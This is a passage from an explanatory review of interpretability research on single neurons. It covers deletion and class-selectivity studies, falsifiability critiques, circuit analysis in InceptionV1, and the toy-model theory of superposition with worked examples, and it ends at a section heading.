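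Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, argued that we learn little from deleting single neurons in networks with so many spare ones, so they ranked the neurons and deleted them cumulatively in that order. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, a similar set of clothing images and CIFAR-10, and averaged each result over 35 or 50 training runs. One ranking used mutual information. Another used a measure similar to class selectivity, based on how much a neuron's behaviour on one class differs from its behaviour on all images.

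Ranking all the neurons of an MNIST network together by mutual information reproduced DeepMind's result that removing the least informative neurons first did more damage than removing neurons at random. Ranking each layer separately generally reversed the result, and removing the informative and selective neurons did the most damage.

Amjad and colleagues explain this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within each group reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose two early-layer neurons have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and deleting them lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points respectively. Two late-layer neurons have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and deleting them lowers accuracy by 0.5 and 1 point. The more selective neuron matters more within each layer, but the two most selective neurons matter least overall, because neurons in late layers are more selective and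 more redundant. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, about 100 of the 500 neurons were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons to stop the network from classifying at all.

This explains a correlation calculated across a whole network well, but it doesn't fully explain the DeepMind result. Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately, and the relation was still negative in the early layers of their CIFAR-10 network, which can't be a result of combining neurons from different layers. The findings may differ because the networks did. Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was convolutional and used batch normalisation. Amjad and colleagues studied only fully connected networks, and they report that the link between selectivity and importance was weak in networks trained with batch normalisation or with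 the older sigmoid nonlinearity instead of ReLU.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, looked for redundancy within the early layers. They generated an image intended to activate one neuron strongly and the rest of its layer weakly, then counted how many neurons in the layer responded to the image more strongly than the target did. In the early layers of a small CIFAR-10 network, more class-selective neurons had more of these potential substitutes, which would explain why deleting them is harmless. In the fully connected layer just before the output, selective neurons had almost none.

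Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the pattern disappeared in VGG16, a larger network trained on ImageNet. Their count is also an indirect measure. They compared raw activations, so a neuron with generally large values would look like a substitute for many others. Neurons that respond to the same image also can't necessarily do the same job. Deleting neurons in pairs is a more direct test. Amjad and colleagues cite such an experiment by Meyes and co-workers on an MNIST network, in which deleting two neurons together often did more damage than the two separate deletions combined.

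A neuron can also be important without being selective. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two on/off neurons and two classes, where the class is "yes" exactly when one neuron is on and the other is off. Neither neuron alone carries any information about the class, but together they determine it. Any selectivity score computed one neuron at a time would therefore be zero for both, even though the network needs both to classify correctly.

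### Deletion in language networks

Similar experiments on text gave more mixed results. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, studied networks for translation and for predicting the next word. All were LSTMs, a recurrent design that was common before transformers. The team trained three versions of each network on different data and ranked the neurons in one version by how closely each matched the most similar neuron in another. They reasoned that if nearly the same neuron appears in several separately trained networks, it probably does something they all need.

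Deleting the top 50 neurons in a translation network, 2.5% of the total, lowered its score by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality. Deleting the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. The network therefore relied heavily on a small share of its neurons, and some of these were interpretable. Several tracked a word's position in the sentence, and others corresponded to punctuation or conjunctions.

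Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to read grammatical and semantic labels from the activations, and used its weights to find the neurons that mattered for each label. A couple of neurons covered the months of the year, while nouns, verbs and adjectives each took several dozen. Small, closed sets of words tended to have dedicated neurons, unlike large, open categories. Deleting the neurons that were best for these labels hurt translation less than deleting the ones that recurred across networks, so the neurons most informative about linguistic labels were only partly the same as those most important to the network.

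They also show how much depends on what happens *after* a deletion. When they kept only the top 10% of neurons for English parts of speech and set the others to zero, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 69.8%. With only the bottom 10% it fell to 15.8%. But when they retrained the classifier on the neurons that remained, it reached 89.1% with the top group and 80.6% with the bottom one. Neurons that had looked worthless thus held much of the information, in a form the original classifier wasn't using. (Giving each word its most common label already scores 91.6%, so the retrained classifiers may have been doing little more than telling words apart.)

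This distinction matters for the best-known readable neuron in a language network, which tracks whether a product review is positive. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) trained a simple classifier to predict a review's sentiment from the network's activations at the end of the review, with and without that neuron. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on four collections of reviews.

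| Neurons used | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Removing the sentiment neuron made almost no difference. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most beat the sentiment neuron on the Stanford data. They concluded that a meaningful amount of the sentiment information lies elsewhere in the network.

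That conclusion is sound, but it covers only whether the information was available in other neurons, because they retrained the classifier after each deletion. They did not test whether the network itself uses the sentiment neuron to predict the next character, which would require deleting the neuron and running the network otherwise unchanged. Although a classifier can manage without the neuron, it is readable and highly informative. The bottom row shows that this one neuron comes within a point of the whole layer on IMDB.

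### What a high selectivity score means

All the comparisons with selectivity depend on the assumption that the index identifies neurons that respond to one class. *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The average index was 0.49 in the last convolutional layer, and 0.84 and 0.85 in the two fully connected layers after it. Those scores seem to show that most neurons in the later layers each responded to a single class.

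But Gale and colleagues also calculated the index for each neuron's *second*-favourite class, and the averages were 0.46, 0.82 and 0.83. One neuron scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. This can happen because the index compares one class with the average of all the others. Suppose a neuron averages 10 on maypoles, 9.7 on chainsaws and about 1 over the remaining 998 classes. Its index is about 9 / 11 = 0.82 for maypoles and 8.7 / 10.7 = 0.81 for chainsaws. With a thousand classes, any neuron that responds weakly to most images will score high, even if it responds strongly to twenty classes.

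The index can fail in other ways. A neuron that responds to a single photograph of a class and to nothing else gets a perfect score of 1, the same as a neuron that responds to every photograph of the class. A neuron that responds strongly to everything, but always slightly more to one class, can score only 0.06 even though its responses separate that class perfectly. Gale and colleagues suggest that such flaws may help explain why DeepMind found that high-scoring neurons mattered so little. That is possible, but they did not test DeepMind's networks, and DeepMind got the same result with mutual information, to which these particular objections don't apply.

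Earlier work by Zhou and others had called a neuron an object detector if at least 75% of its top images showed the same kind of object. Gale and colleagues found a neuron for which 95 of the top 100 images were Monarch butterflies, but its most common response to a Monarch was zero. In a follow-up, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained to identify objects or scenes?* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues chose the activation level that best separated Monarchs from other images, and over 99% of the images above that level were not Monarchs. They found similar problems in neurons that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors in two other networks.

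These neurons are certainly poor detectors of whole classes, but they may still have a clear meaning. Gale and colleagues scored them against the classes in the data set, so a neuron that consistently responded to a black and orange pattern would fail the test. It would miss Monarchs with folded wings and respond to many other things.

### Which claims survive

Later studies have supported DeepMind's central finding that class selectivity is a poor guide to how much overall accuracy a network loses when we delete a neuron. Zhou's team reproduced it. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) found much the same in a case that should have favoured selectivity. They used a network trained to recognise both faces and objects, in which a distinct group of neurons was already known to matter for faces. They ranked neurons by four measures of face selectivity and compared each ranking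 with the damage from deletion. The strongest correlation was only −0.29.

The broader claim in DeepMind's announcement, that interpretable neurons are no more important than confusing ones, does not hold. The team measured how selective neurons were for classes and how much deleting them reduced average accuracy. The bed neuron has an obvious meaning and a clear function, but neither measure reflects them.

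Zhou's team also overstated its case when it called highly selective neurons "crucial for recognizing specific classes", which is true of some but not of many others. Leavitt and Morcos noted that the class most harmed by deleting a neuron is not always the one the neuron is most selective for. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, found that the two usually differ, although a neuron's importance for a class was weakly associated with its selectivity for that class. The experiments do support the claim that many individual neurons matter a great deal to a few classes, and more than random directions do, but identifying those classes requires deleting the neuron and measuring the effect.

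These experiments leave open whether selective neurons are harmful. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) gave the idea some support when it found that deleting selective neurons lowered accuracy on the category they responded to and raised it on the others. So the same neuron can help with one class and reduce accuracy on the rest, and whether deleting it looks harmful depends on which classes we count. But deletion can't show whether a network would have done better if it had never developed such neurons.

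The little evidence from this period on features other than classes points against DeepMind's headline. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 experiment in which Ukita deleted neurons according to how selective they were for edge orientation. Deleting the highly selective neurons hurt accuracy more than deleting the others. According to Amjad and colleagues, this was true of the early layers, and deletions in deeper layers had little overall effect.

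## Two opposite conclusions about single neurons in 2020

In March 2020 Leavitt and Morcos (the lead author of DeepMind's deletion study) published an experiment testing whether networks have to develop class-selective neurons at all, which deletion can't show. They concluded that image classifiers mostly don't need such neurons and sometimes do better with fewer. In the same month Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, which reported that most of the neurons they had studied made sense, as did the weights between them.

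### Training networks against selectivity

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term:

loss = cross-entropy − α × (mean class selectivity)

The mean is DeepMind's selectivity index averaged over the neurons in each layer, and then over the layers, so that wide layers don't dominate. It leaves out the output layer, whose neurons have to be selective. The researchers choose α before training. If α is −1, a network with a cross-entropy of 0.69 and a mean selectivity of 0.35 has a loss of 1.04. Training can then lower the loss by making neurons less selective, as long as the cross-entropy rises by less than the selectivity penalty falls. A positive α rewards selectivity instead.

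They trained 20 networks at each setting, using two residual architectures and a version of VGG16. Tiny ImageNet, one of their two data sets, contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network and data | Mean selectivity, no penalty | Mean selectivity, with penalty | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | Rises from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
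| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 2.5 times lower | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 20 times lower | Falls by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 5 times lower | Falls by 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 10 times lower | Falls by about 1 point |

These networks normally learn far more class selectivity than they need. The evidence that selectivity is harmful is weaker, since only one of the three networks improved. Many penalties that restrain a network during training improve its performance on new images, which might partly explain the gain on Tiny ImageNet.

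When Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity instead, accuracy fell even at the smallest strength they tried, and at α = 5 ResNet18 got only about 25% of the test images right. They considered two mundane explanations. The first was that the reward had made neurons stop responding to anything, as many in ResNet20 had. Replacing the ReLU with a "leaky" version, which lets a fraction of each negative value through, revived all of these dead neurons but recovered little of the lost accuracy. The second was that neurons had raised their selectivity scores by responding to almost no images. But when ResNet20 had already lost 5 percentage points of accuracy, most of its neurons still responded to over 80% of the images.

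The effect also depended on depth, and selectivity was easiest to do without in the early layers. Penalising it only in the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and did little or no harm to ResNet20's. Penalising it only in the last three raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point at best and lowered ResNet20's.

In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested the same kind of networks on degraded pictures. With ordinary corruptions such as blur or noise, a selectivity penalty of −2 raised ResNet18's average accuracy from 13.5% to 17%, and some penalty helped with all 15 types of corruption. But less selective networks did worse on adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly in ways calculated to fool that particular network.

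### Did the selectivity move elsewhere?

A network could satisfy the penalty and still keep its class-selective signals. Suppose one neuron carries a signal for cats and another a signal for trucks. Training could replace them with a neuron that carries twice the cat signal plus the truck signal, and a neuron that carries the cat signal plus twice the truck signal. Both would be less selective, but a later layer could recover a pure cat signal by doubling the first and subtracting the second. The selectivity would have moved from the neurons to other directions, so the experiment would not show whether networks need class-selective directions in general.

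The first of Leavitt and Morcos's two checks used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for weighted sums of neurons in one network that rise and fall together with weighted sums in another. CCA ignores rotations and other reversible linear mixtures, so the cat and truck example would count as no change. Two networks trained with identical settings still differ a little because they start from different random weights. Leavitt and Morcos therefore measured the distance between every pair of the 20 networks with the same penalty, and compared it with the distance from those networks to 20 unpenalised ones. The penalised networks were significantly farther from the unpenalised ones than from each other at every penalty strength except the weakest one in ResNet18.

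This shows that the penalty did more than remix the same signals, but not that the extra difference is lost selectivity, because CCA does not use class information. If a network had moved its cat signal onto a mixture of neurons and also changed in some unrelated way, the distance would still have grown.

As a second check, they searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions, one for each neuron in the layer, with the highest mean selectivity. They fitted the directions on one set of images and measured their mean selectivity on another. It fell as the penalty grew stronger, which they took as evidence that selectivity had decreased along all directions, not only along those of individual neurons.

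Three things limit that conclusion. First, the best directions were always more selective than the neurons, although a search for the maximum would be expected to give this result. Second, in the last two convolutional layers the score hardly changed with the penalty, so combinations of neurons still carried class information that was largely gone from the individual neurons. This is to be expected, because the output layer has to read the classes from weighted sums of those neurons. Third, the search considered only directions at right angles to each other. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, using overlapping directions, no set of directions at right angles can contain them all.

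The index may also score mixtures of neurons too low. It requires readings of zero or more, but mixtures can have negative readings, so Leavitt and Morcos shifted each direction's readings up until the lowest was zero. For example, a direction that averages 3 on trucks and 1 on other classes would have an index of 2/4 = 0.5 without a shift. If a single odd image has a reading of −4, the shift raises the averages to 7 and 5, and the index drops to 2/12, or about 0.17, even though the direction separates trucks from the rest as well as before. This alone would not explain why the scores for mixtures fell as the penalty rose.

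### Selective neurons in the first epoch

If networks can do without class-selective neurons, it is puzzling that they learn so many. Leavitt and Morcos returned to this puzzle with three colleagues in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai et al., 2023). They tracked selectivity in a 50-layer residual network over 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in every part of the network during the first epoch. In the first three of the network's four blocks, it then fell quickly over the next few epochs and levelled off, but it stayed high in the last block.

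They next penalised selectivity in the first three blocks, with α at −20, far stronger than most of the penalties in the 2020 study. Networks penalised from the start ended up clearly less accurate, but those penalised from the fifth epoch onward, or after just one epoch, did almost as well as normal ones. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the selective neurons in a trained network's early and middle layers remain from a brief period when training depended on them. They suspect that a network at first behaves almost like a single linear layer, so early neurons can learn crude shortcuts to the classes and later layers can pass them along. In support of this, they found that early and late layers represented images much more similarly in the first epochs than afterwards.

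The timing is striking, but a large demand of almost any kind might derail training that early. An untrained network guessing among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of about 6.9. If its mean selectivity rose to 0.3, a penalty weight of 20 would add 6 to the loss, so the network would be under nearly as much pressure to suppress selectivity as to classify anything. With a weight of 1 (α = −1), starting the penalty at the beginning of training made little difference. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first few epochs, instead of penalizing it, also did harm. When the researchers switched off an early penalty, networks recovered over 20 epochs or more.

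The deletion results are also more modest than the paper's use of "critical" suggests. In the early and middle blocks, deleting the most selective neurons did more damage in the first epochs than later, but deleting random neurons did even more damage at every stage of training. Deleting the selective neurons did more damage than random deletion only in the last block.

### The demand for falsifiable claims

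Later in 2020 Leavitt and Morcos expanded their doubts into a general criticism of the field in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. Their first example was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to the network's decision. Other researchers had found that many of these methods produce nearly the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights. Some of the maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector. They looked convincing because people find edges meaningful, but they revealed little about the network.

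Their second example was research on single neurons, and they listed the articles by Olah's group among the work that rests only on pictures or other qualitative evidence. They argued that a striking picture of what activates a neuron encourages people to assume that the picture represents how the neuron behaves in general, that the neuron handles some distinct part of the task, and that the rest of the network works in the same way. They said researchers should "question their 'wow'" and test each assumption.

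They illustrated this by improving one hypothesis in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (DNN means deep neural network) can't be proved false because nobody has defined "foundation". The prediction that selective neurons will exist if selectivity matters can be proved false, but it is a weak test because such neurons might exist without mattering. A better prediction is that deleting them will lower accuracy. The best version compares the damage from deleting curve-selective neurons with that from deleting curve-selective directions.

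The criticism is fair to a good deal of earlier work, such as the 2013 work that judged random directions by eye. It also applies to their own evidence. The penalty experiment is quantitative and could have come out the other way, but it concerns classes rather than features. They described an experiment on curves as the strongest test but had not run it, and that experiment bears most directly on whether neurons for features matter.

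### Circuits of readable neurons

*Zoom In* makes three claims that Olah and colleagues called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions, which are often single neurons. The second is that weights connect features into "circuits" that researchers can study rigorously. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues thought it was useful to state such claims strongly even if they might be wrong, and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong.

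They drew their main examples from InceptionV1. One is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. Several kinds of evidence support calling them curve detectors. Images optimised to activate the neurons contain curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. The neurons also respond to artificial curves, but only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners. As a curve is rotated, one neuron's response fades while the response of the next in the family grows.

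The remaining evidence comes from the weights. Each curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, laid out along the path of the curve, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. Later neurons for circles and spirals receive input from the curve detectors, as one would expect. The researchers also set the weights by hand, based on their understanding of the mechanism, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that a curve detector might have a rare second trigger that all these tests miss.

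A larger circuit recognises dog heads. Over three layers, it has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, and each pathway inhibits the other. Neurons in a later layer respond to heads facing either way. The network could have learned something cruder, such as a neuron that responds to any jumble of fur, eyes and snout.

Olah and colleagues saw circuits as an answer to the complaint that interpretability isn't scientific. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong. This test is close to the standard Leavitt and Morcos set later that year, but it differs in scale, because a claim about one circuit can be very well supported without showing how much of the network consists of such circuits.

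*Zoom In* offers much less evidence on that point. It reports a belief, formed over "thousands of hours" of looking at neurons, that typical neurons, "or in some cases, other directions", are understandable. It gives no count, random sample or score. It describes its evidence that features recur across networks as anecdotal. That evidence was that curve detectors had appeared in the four image classifiers shown, which included AlexNet and a residual network. Results for language models have been quite different. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a later attempt to write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2 with the help of GPT-4. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 neurons, or about 1.7%.

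### Cats, cars and the word "superposition"

Some neurons in InceptionV1 could not be explained this way either. The best known is neuron 55 in layer 4e, which responds to cats and cars. *Feature Visualization* had already shown it in 2017. In a glossary, Olah and colleagues defined "polysemantic" neurons as responding to "multiple unrelated latent variables" (underlying properties of the input), and contrasted them with "pure" neurons, which later papers call monosemantic. A dog-head neuron that responds to both left-facing and right-facing heads is not polysemantic by this definition, because both are views of the same thing.

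The images generated to activate neuron 55 showed only a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, points out that if the neuron responded to an unnoticed property shared by cats and cars, such as sleekness, the images should also show snakes and ferrets. A shared property is therefore unlikely, though there could be one that nobody has thought of.

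A second case in *Zoom In* suggests why mixed neurons exist. A neuron in layer 4c detects cars, with weights that favour windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Its strongest connections to the next layer lead to several neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs, rather than to another car neuron. Olah and colleagues called this phenomenon "superposition".

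The network had already separated cars into a neuron of their own before it mixed them with dogs, which suggests that the mixing was not a failure to tell the two apart. They proposed that the mixing frees a neuron for something else. Pictures seldom contain both a car and a dog's head, so a later layer can usually determine from the other active neurons which of the two is present.

They inferred this from the weights of a single circuit. They did not measure how well later layers recover the car signal, test whether the network would have been less accurate with a dedicated car neuron, or estimate how many features the layer stores in this way. At this stage, superposition was a plausible guess about polysemantic neurons in general, supported by one good example.

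### Units in a classifier and an image generator

A third study from 2020 found readable neurons using the kind of measurement that Leavitt and Morcos had asked for. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) updated Network Dissection and applied it to a VGG16 network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. A second network, trained to outline objects in pictures, now supplied labels for 1,825 concepts. The 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer included matches for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One neuron responded to airplanes, although the training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but never "airplane". This neuron alone distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy on ImageNet photographs, which the network had not trained on. Guessing would give 50%.

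They then deleted neurons and measured how well the network could tell one kind of scene from all the others. For ski resorts, the four most important neurons responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Neurons deleted | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) | Choosing among all 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
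| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held across all 365 scenes. Deleting a scene's 20 most important neurons lowered accuracy on it to 53.0% on average, while deleting the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. For ski resorts, Bau and colleagues picked the important neurons using the training images and measured the loss in accuracy on new ones, to guard against losses that were large only by chance. They did not repeat the comparison with random directions, however, so these figures don't show that 20 neurons do better than 20 well-chosen mixtures of neurons would.

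The neurons that matched concepts best tended to be important for many kinds of scene, while those important for only one kind or none were harder to interpret. This fits the examples, since snow and trees help to identify many places. It also means that class selectivity is a poor way to find interpretable neurons.

Bau and colleagues also studied generators, networks that produce pictures instead of labelling them. In a generator for photographs of churches, they found the 20 neurons in one layer that best matched trees and set those neurons to zero. This reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The pictures still looked realistic, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Forcing 20 "door" neurons to a high value added a door in a style that suited the building, but it hardly ever added one in the sky or on a tree.

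This is strong evidence that the neurons play a causal role, and Leavitt and Morcos praised an earlier paper on the same method as a good example of a testable hypothesis. But the result is not evidence that each concept has its own neuron, because the edits required groups of 20 neurons and still left nearly half the area of trees in place. In a generator of kitchens, one neuron's activity predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would have a large window, yet some windows appeared when that neuron was inactive.

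### Where the conclusions conflict

The selectivity penalty does not necessarily remove readable neurons, which resolves much of the apparent contradiction. An edge detector responds about equally to all classes, so the penalty hardly affects it. The penalty does affect a neuron that responds to one kind of object, but its index can be lowered in more than one way. In a ten-class data set, a neuron that averages 9 on cats and 0 on everything else has an index of 1. If it also averages 9 on cars, its mean for the nine classes other than cats becomes 1, and the index falls to (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8. If it averages 9 on five classes, the index is 0.38. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making neurons polysemantic. Leavitt and Morcos measured accuracy and selectivity, not what the neurons in their penalised networks came to respond to. Those networks may have had fewer readable neurons,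 different readable neurons, or many polysemantic neurons like number 55.

The studies also describe different kinds of network. The penalty experiment shows that a network could have learned to classify well with little class selectivity. *Zoom In* and the ski-resort experiment explain particular networks that were trained without the penalty. A network that might have learned to recognise ski resorts without a snow neuron can still depend on the one it has, so the existence of an equally good alternative is a weak objection for someone who wants to understand that network.

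The alternative does matter to the third claim in *Zoom In*, that the same features form in every good image classifier. If that is true, they should still form under a penalty that leaves accuracy intact. Curve detectors probably would, since curves occur in most classes, but dog-head detectors might not. Neither group looked for these detectors in the penalised networks, although it would have been easy.

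The two groups disagree about what researchers should focus on. Leavitt and Morcos thought that class selectivity in single neurons might be a "red herring" and that the field should move to properties spread across many neurons. Olah and colleagues thought that studying networks neuron by neuron was already working. But they disagree less than it seems, because *Zoom In* defines features as directions and treats polysemantic neurons as a major obstacle.

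Olah and colleagues suggested two ways around that obstacle. Researchers could "unfold" a trained network so that each polysemantic neuron becomes several neurons that each respond to one feature, or they could train networks that have no polysemantic neurons. The penalty experiment gives some reason to doubt the second approach, because even the mildest pressure to make neurons favour a single class lowered accuracy. Classes are not the same as features, so pressure to make neurons respond to a single feature might reduce accuracy less. But if networks mix features because they have fewer neurons than features, preventing the mixing would force them to drop some features.

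## Storing more features than neurons, the theory of superposition

In 2020 superposition was a guess based on one circuit in one image classifier. It is hard to test in a real network because nobody has a list of the network's features to compare with its number of neurons. In their 2022 toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by making up the features. They trained very small networks to compress these features into fewer dimensions and then recover them, and examined the weights to see which features the networks had kept and how those features shared the dimensions.

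### The toy model

Each training example is a list *x* of *d* numbers, one for each feature. A feature is absent (zero) with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. At 90% sparsity, each feature is present in one example in ten. Elhage and colleagues argue that many real features are sparse, since few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King and few positions in a photograph contain a dog's head. Each feature also has an importance *I*. For example, a floppy-ear detector is more useful than most features to a network that classifies dog breeds.

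The network multiplies *x* by a matrix *W* to get a shorter list *h* = *Wx* with *m* numbers. Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature, so *h* is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's value. The network then takes a reading along every feature's direction, adds a constant *b* for each feature (the bias), and applies a ReLU:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

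The loss is the sum of each feature's squared error, weighted by the feature's importance, or Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)². It does not reward superposition as such, since training could also reduce it by keeping *m* of the features and dropping the rest.

One set of networks had five features and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features in two "antipodal" pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly. The less important features began to share dimensions first, and the most important ones joined them only at high sparsity.

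A comparison network without the final ReLU always kept the *m* most important features and dropped the others, however sparse they were. The loss of such a linear network is roughly the sum of two terms:

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first term falls as the network represents more features. The second term is the interference, summed over all pairs of different features, and it grows whenever two features' directions overlap. In a linear network, the benefit of representing more than *m* features never outweighs the interference.

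The ReLU removes much of the interference. If only one feature is present and its direction points partly away from that of an absent feature, the reading for the absent feature is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, leaving no error. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive readings, but it shrinks the readings of features that are present. Most of the remaining error comes from inputs in which overlapping features are present together, and these inputs are rare when features are sparse.

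### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, works through the smallest possible case, which has two features and a layer with one dimension. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), independently of the other. Suppose each is present with probability *p* = 0.05.

The layer could store the first feature and always output 0 for the second. This gives an error of 1 whenever the second feature is present, so the average error is 0.05. It could instead store the two features in opposite directions, with *h* equal to the first minus the second. The readout is then ReLU(*h*) for the first feature and ReLU(−*h*) for the second.

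| Features present | How often | *h* | Readout | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Only the first | 4.75% | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Only the second | 4.75% | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The average error is 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005, a tenth of the error from dropping a feature. In general, sharing gives an error of 2*p*² and dropping gives an error of *p*, so sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half. This comparison slightly favours sharing, because a layer that drops the second feature could output that feature's average, 0.05, instead of zero. The error from dropping would then be 0.0475, and sharing would be better only when *p* is below one third.

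How much of each feature can be recovered also depends on the readout. Each feature has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the ReLU readout leaves an average squared error of 0.0025 per feature, so it explains about 95% of the variance. A linear readout can't explain more than 50%, however rare the features are, because half of the variation in *h* comes from the other feature and multiplying *h* by a constant can't separate the two. Researchers often test for a feature by fitting a linear readout, known as a probe. Here, a researcher using a probe could conclude that the layer only half represents each feature, even though a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly.

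### Three features in two dimensions

Three directions of length one can be placed in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so that the inner product of any two is −1/2. If only one feature is present, with a positive value *t*, the readings along the three directions are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the recovery is exact.

When two features are present, the ReLU readout can fail even though the plane still contains the information. If their values are 1 and 0.4, the readings are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the ReLU outputs zero for the weaker feature. A more elaborate decoder, designed for at most two features at once, could recover both values exactly, because each point in the plane corresponds to only one such combination.

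If all three features are present with the same value, their directions cancel and *h* is zero, just as when none is present, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with colours, using one direction each for red, green and blue. A dark red with the values (1/3, 0, 0) maps to the same point as a salmon pink with the values (1, 2/3, 2/3). If we allow only colours that mix at most two of the three, no two colours share a point, but we can no longer represent salmon or white.

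### How much overlap is unavoidable

Better arrangements can spread overlap more evenly, but they can't get rid of it. For *d* directions of length one in *m* dimensions, take the inner product of each direction with every other one, square the results and add them up. The total is at least

d(d − m) / m

For the three directions above, the bound is 3 × 1 / 2 = 1.5. The six ordered pairs each contribute (−1/2)² = 0.25, for a total of 1.5, so no other arrangement can have less overlap. The regular pentagon also reaches its bound of 7.5.

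The bound follows from the *d* × *d* table of inner products between the directions. This table has at most *m* nonzero eigenvalues, because the directions lie in *m* dimensions. The eigenvalues add up to *d*, because each of the *d* diagonal entries is a direction's inner product with itself, which is 1. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when all *m* eigenvalues equal *d*/*m*, giving *d*²/*m*. Subtracting the *d* ones on the diagonal leaves a minimum of *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m* for the off-diagonal entries.

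The smallest possible average squared overlap between pairs of features is (*d* − *m*) / (*m*(*d* − 1)), which is below 1/*m* whenever *m* is greater than one. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap can therefore be as low as about 0.03, however many features there are. Overlaps in the two-dimensional examples are around one half, so superposition is more plausible in wide layers than those examples suggest. But small overlaps add up when many features are present at once.

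Shi and colleagues stress that the bound concerns the geometry of the directions, and that the size of the error also depends on the readout and on which features occur together. With a linear readout and uncorrelated features of equal variance, the lowest possible total error equals the variance of *d* − *m* features, which is what the layer would lose by storing *m* features perfectly and dropping the rest. Overlap therefore doesn't reduce the total error unless the readout is nonlinear or the features have further structure.

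### Sharp transitions and regular shapes

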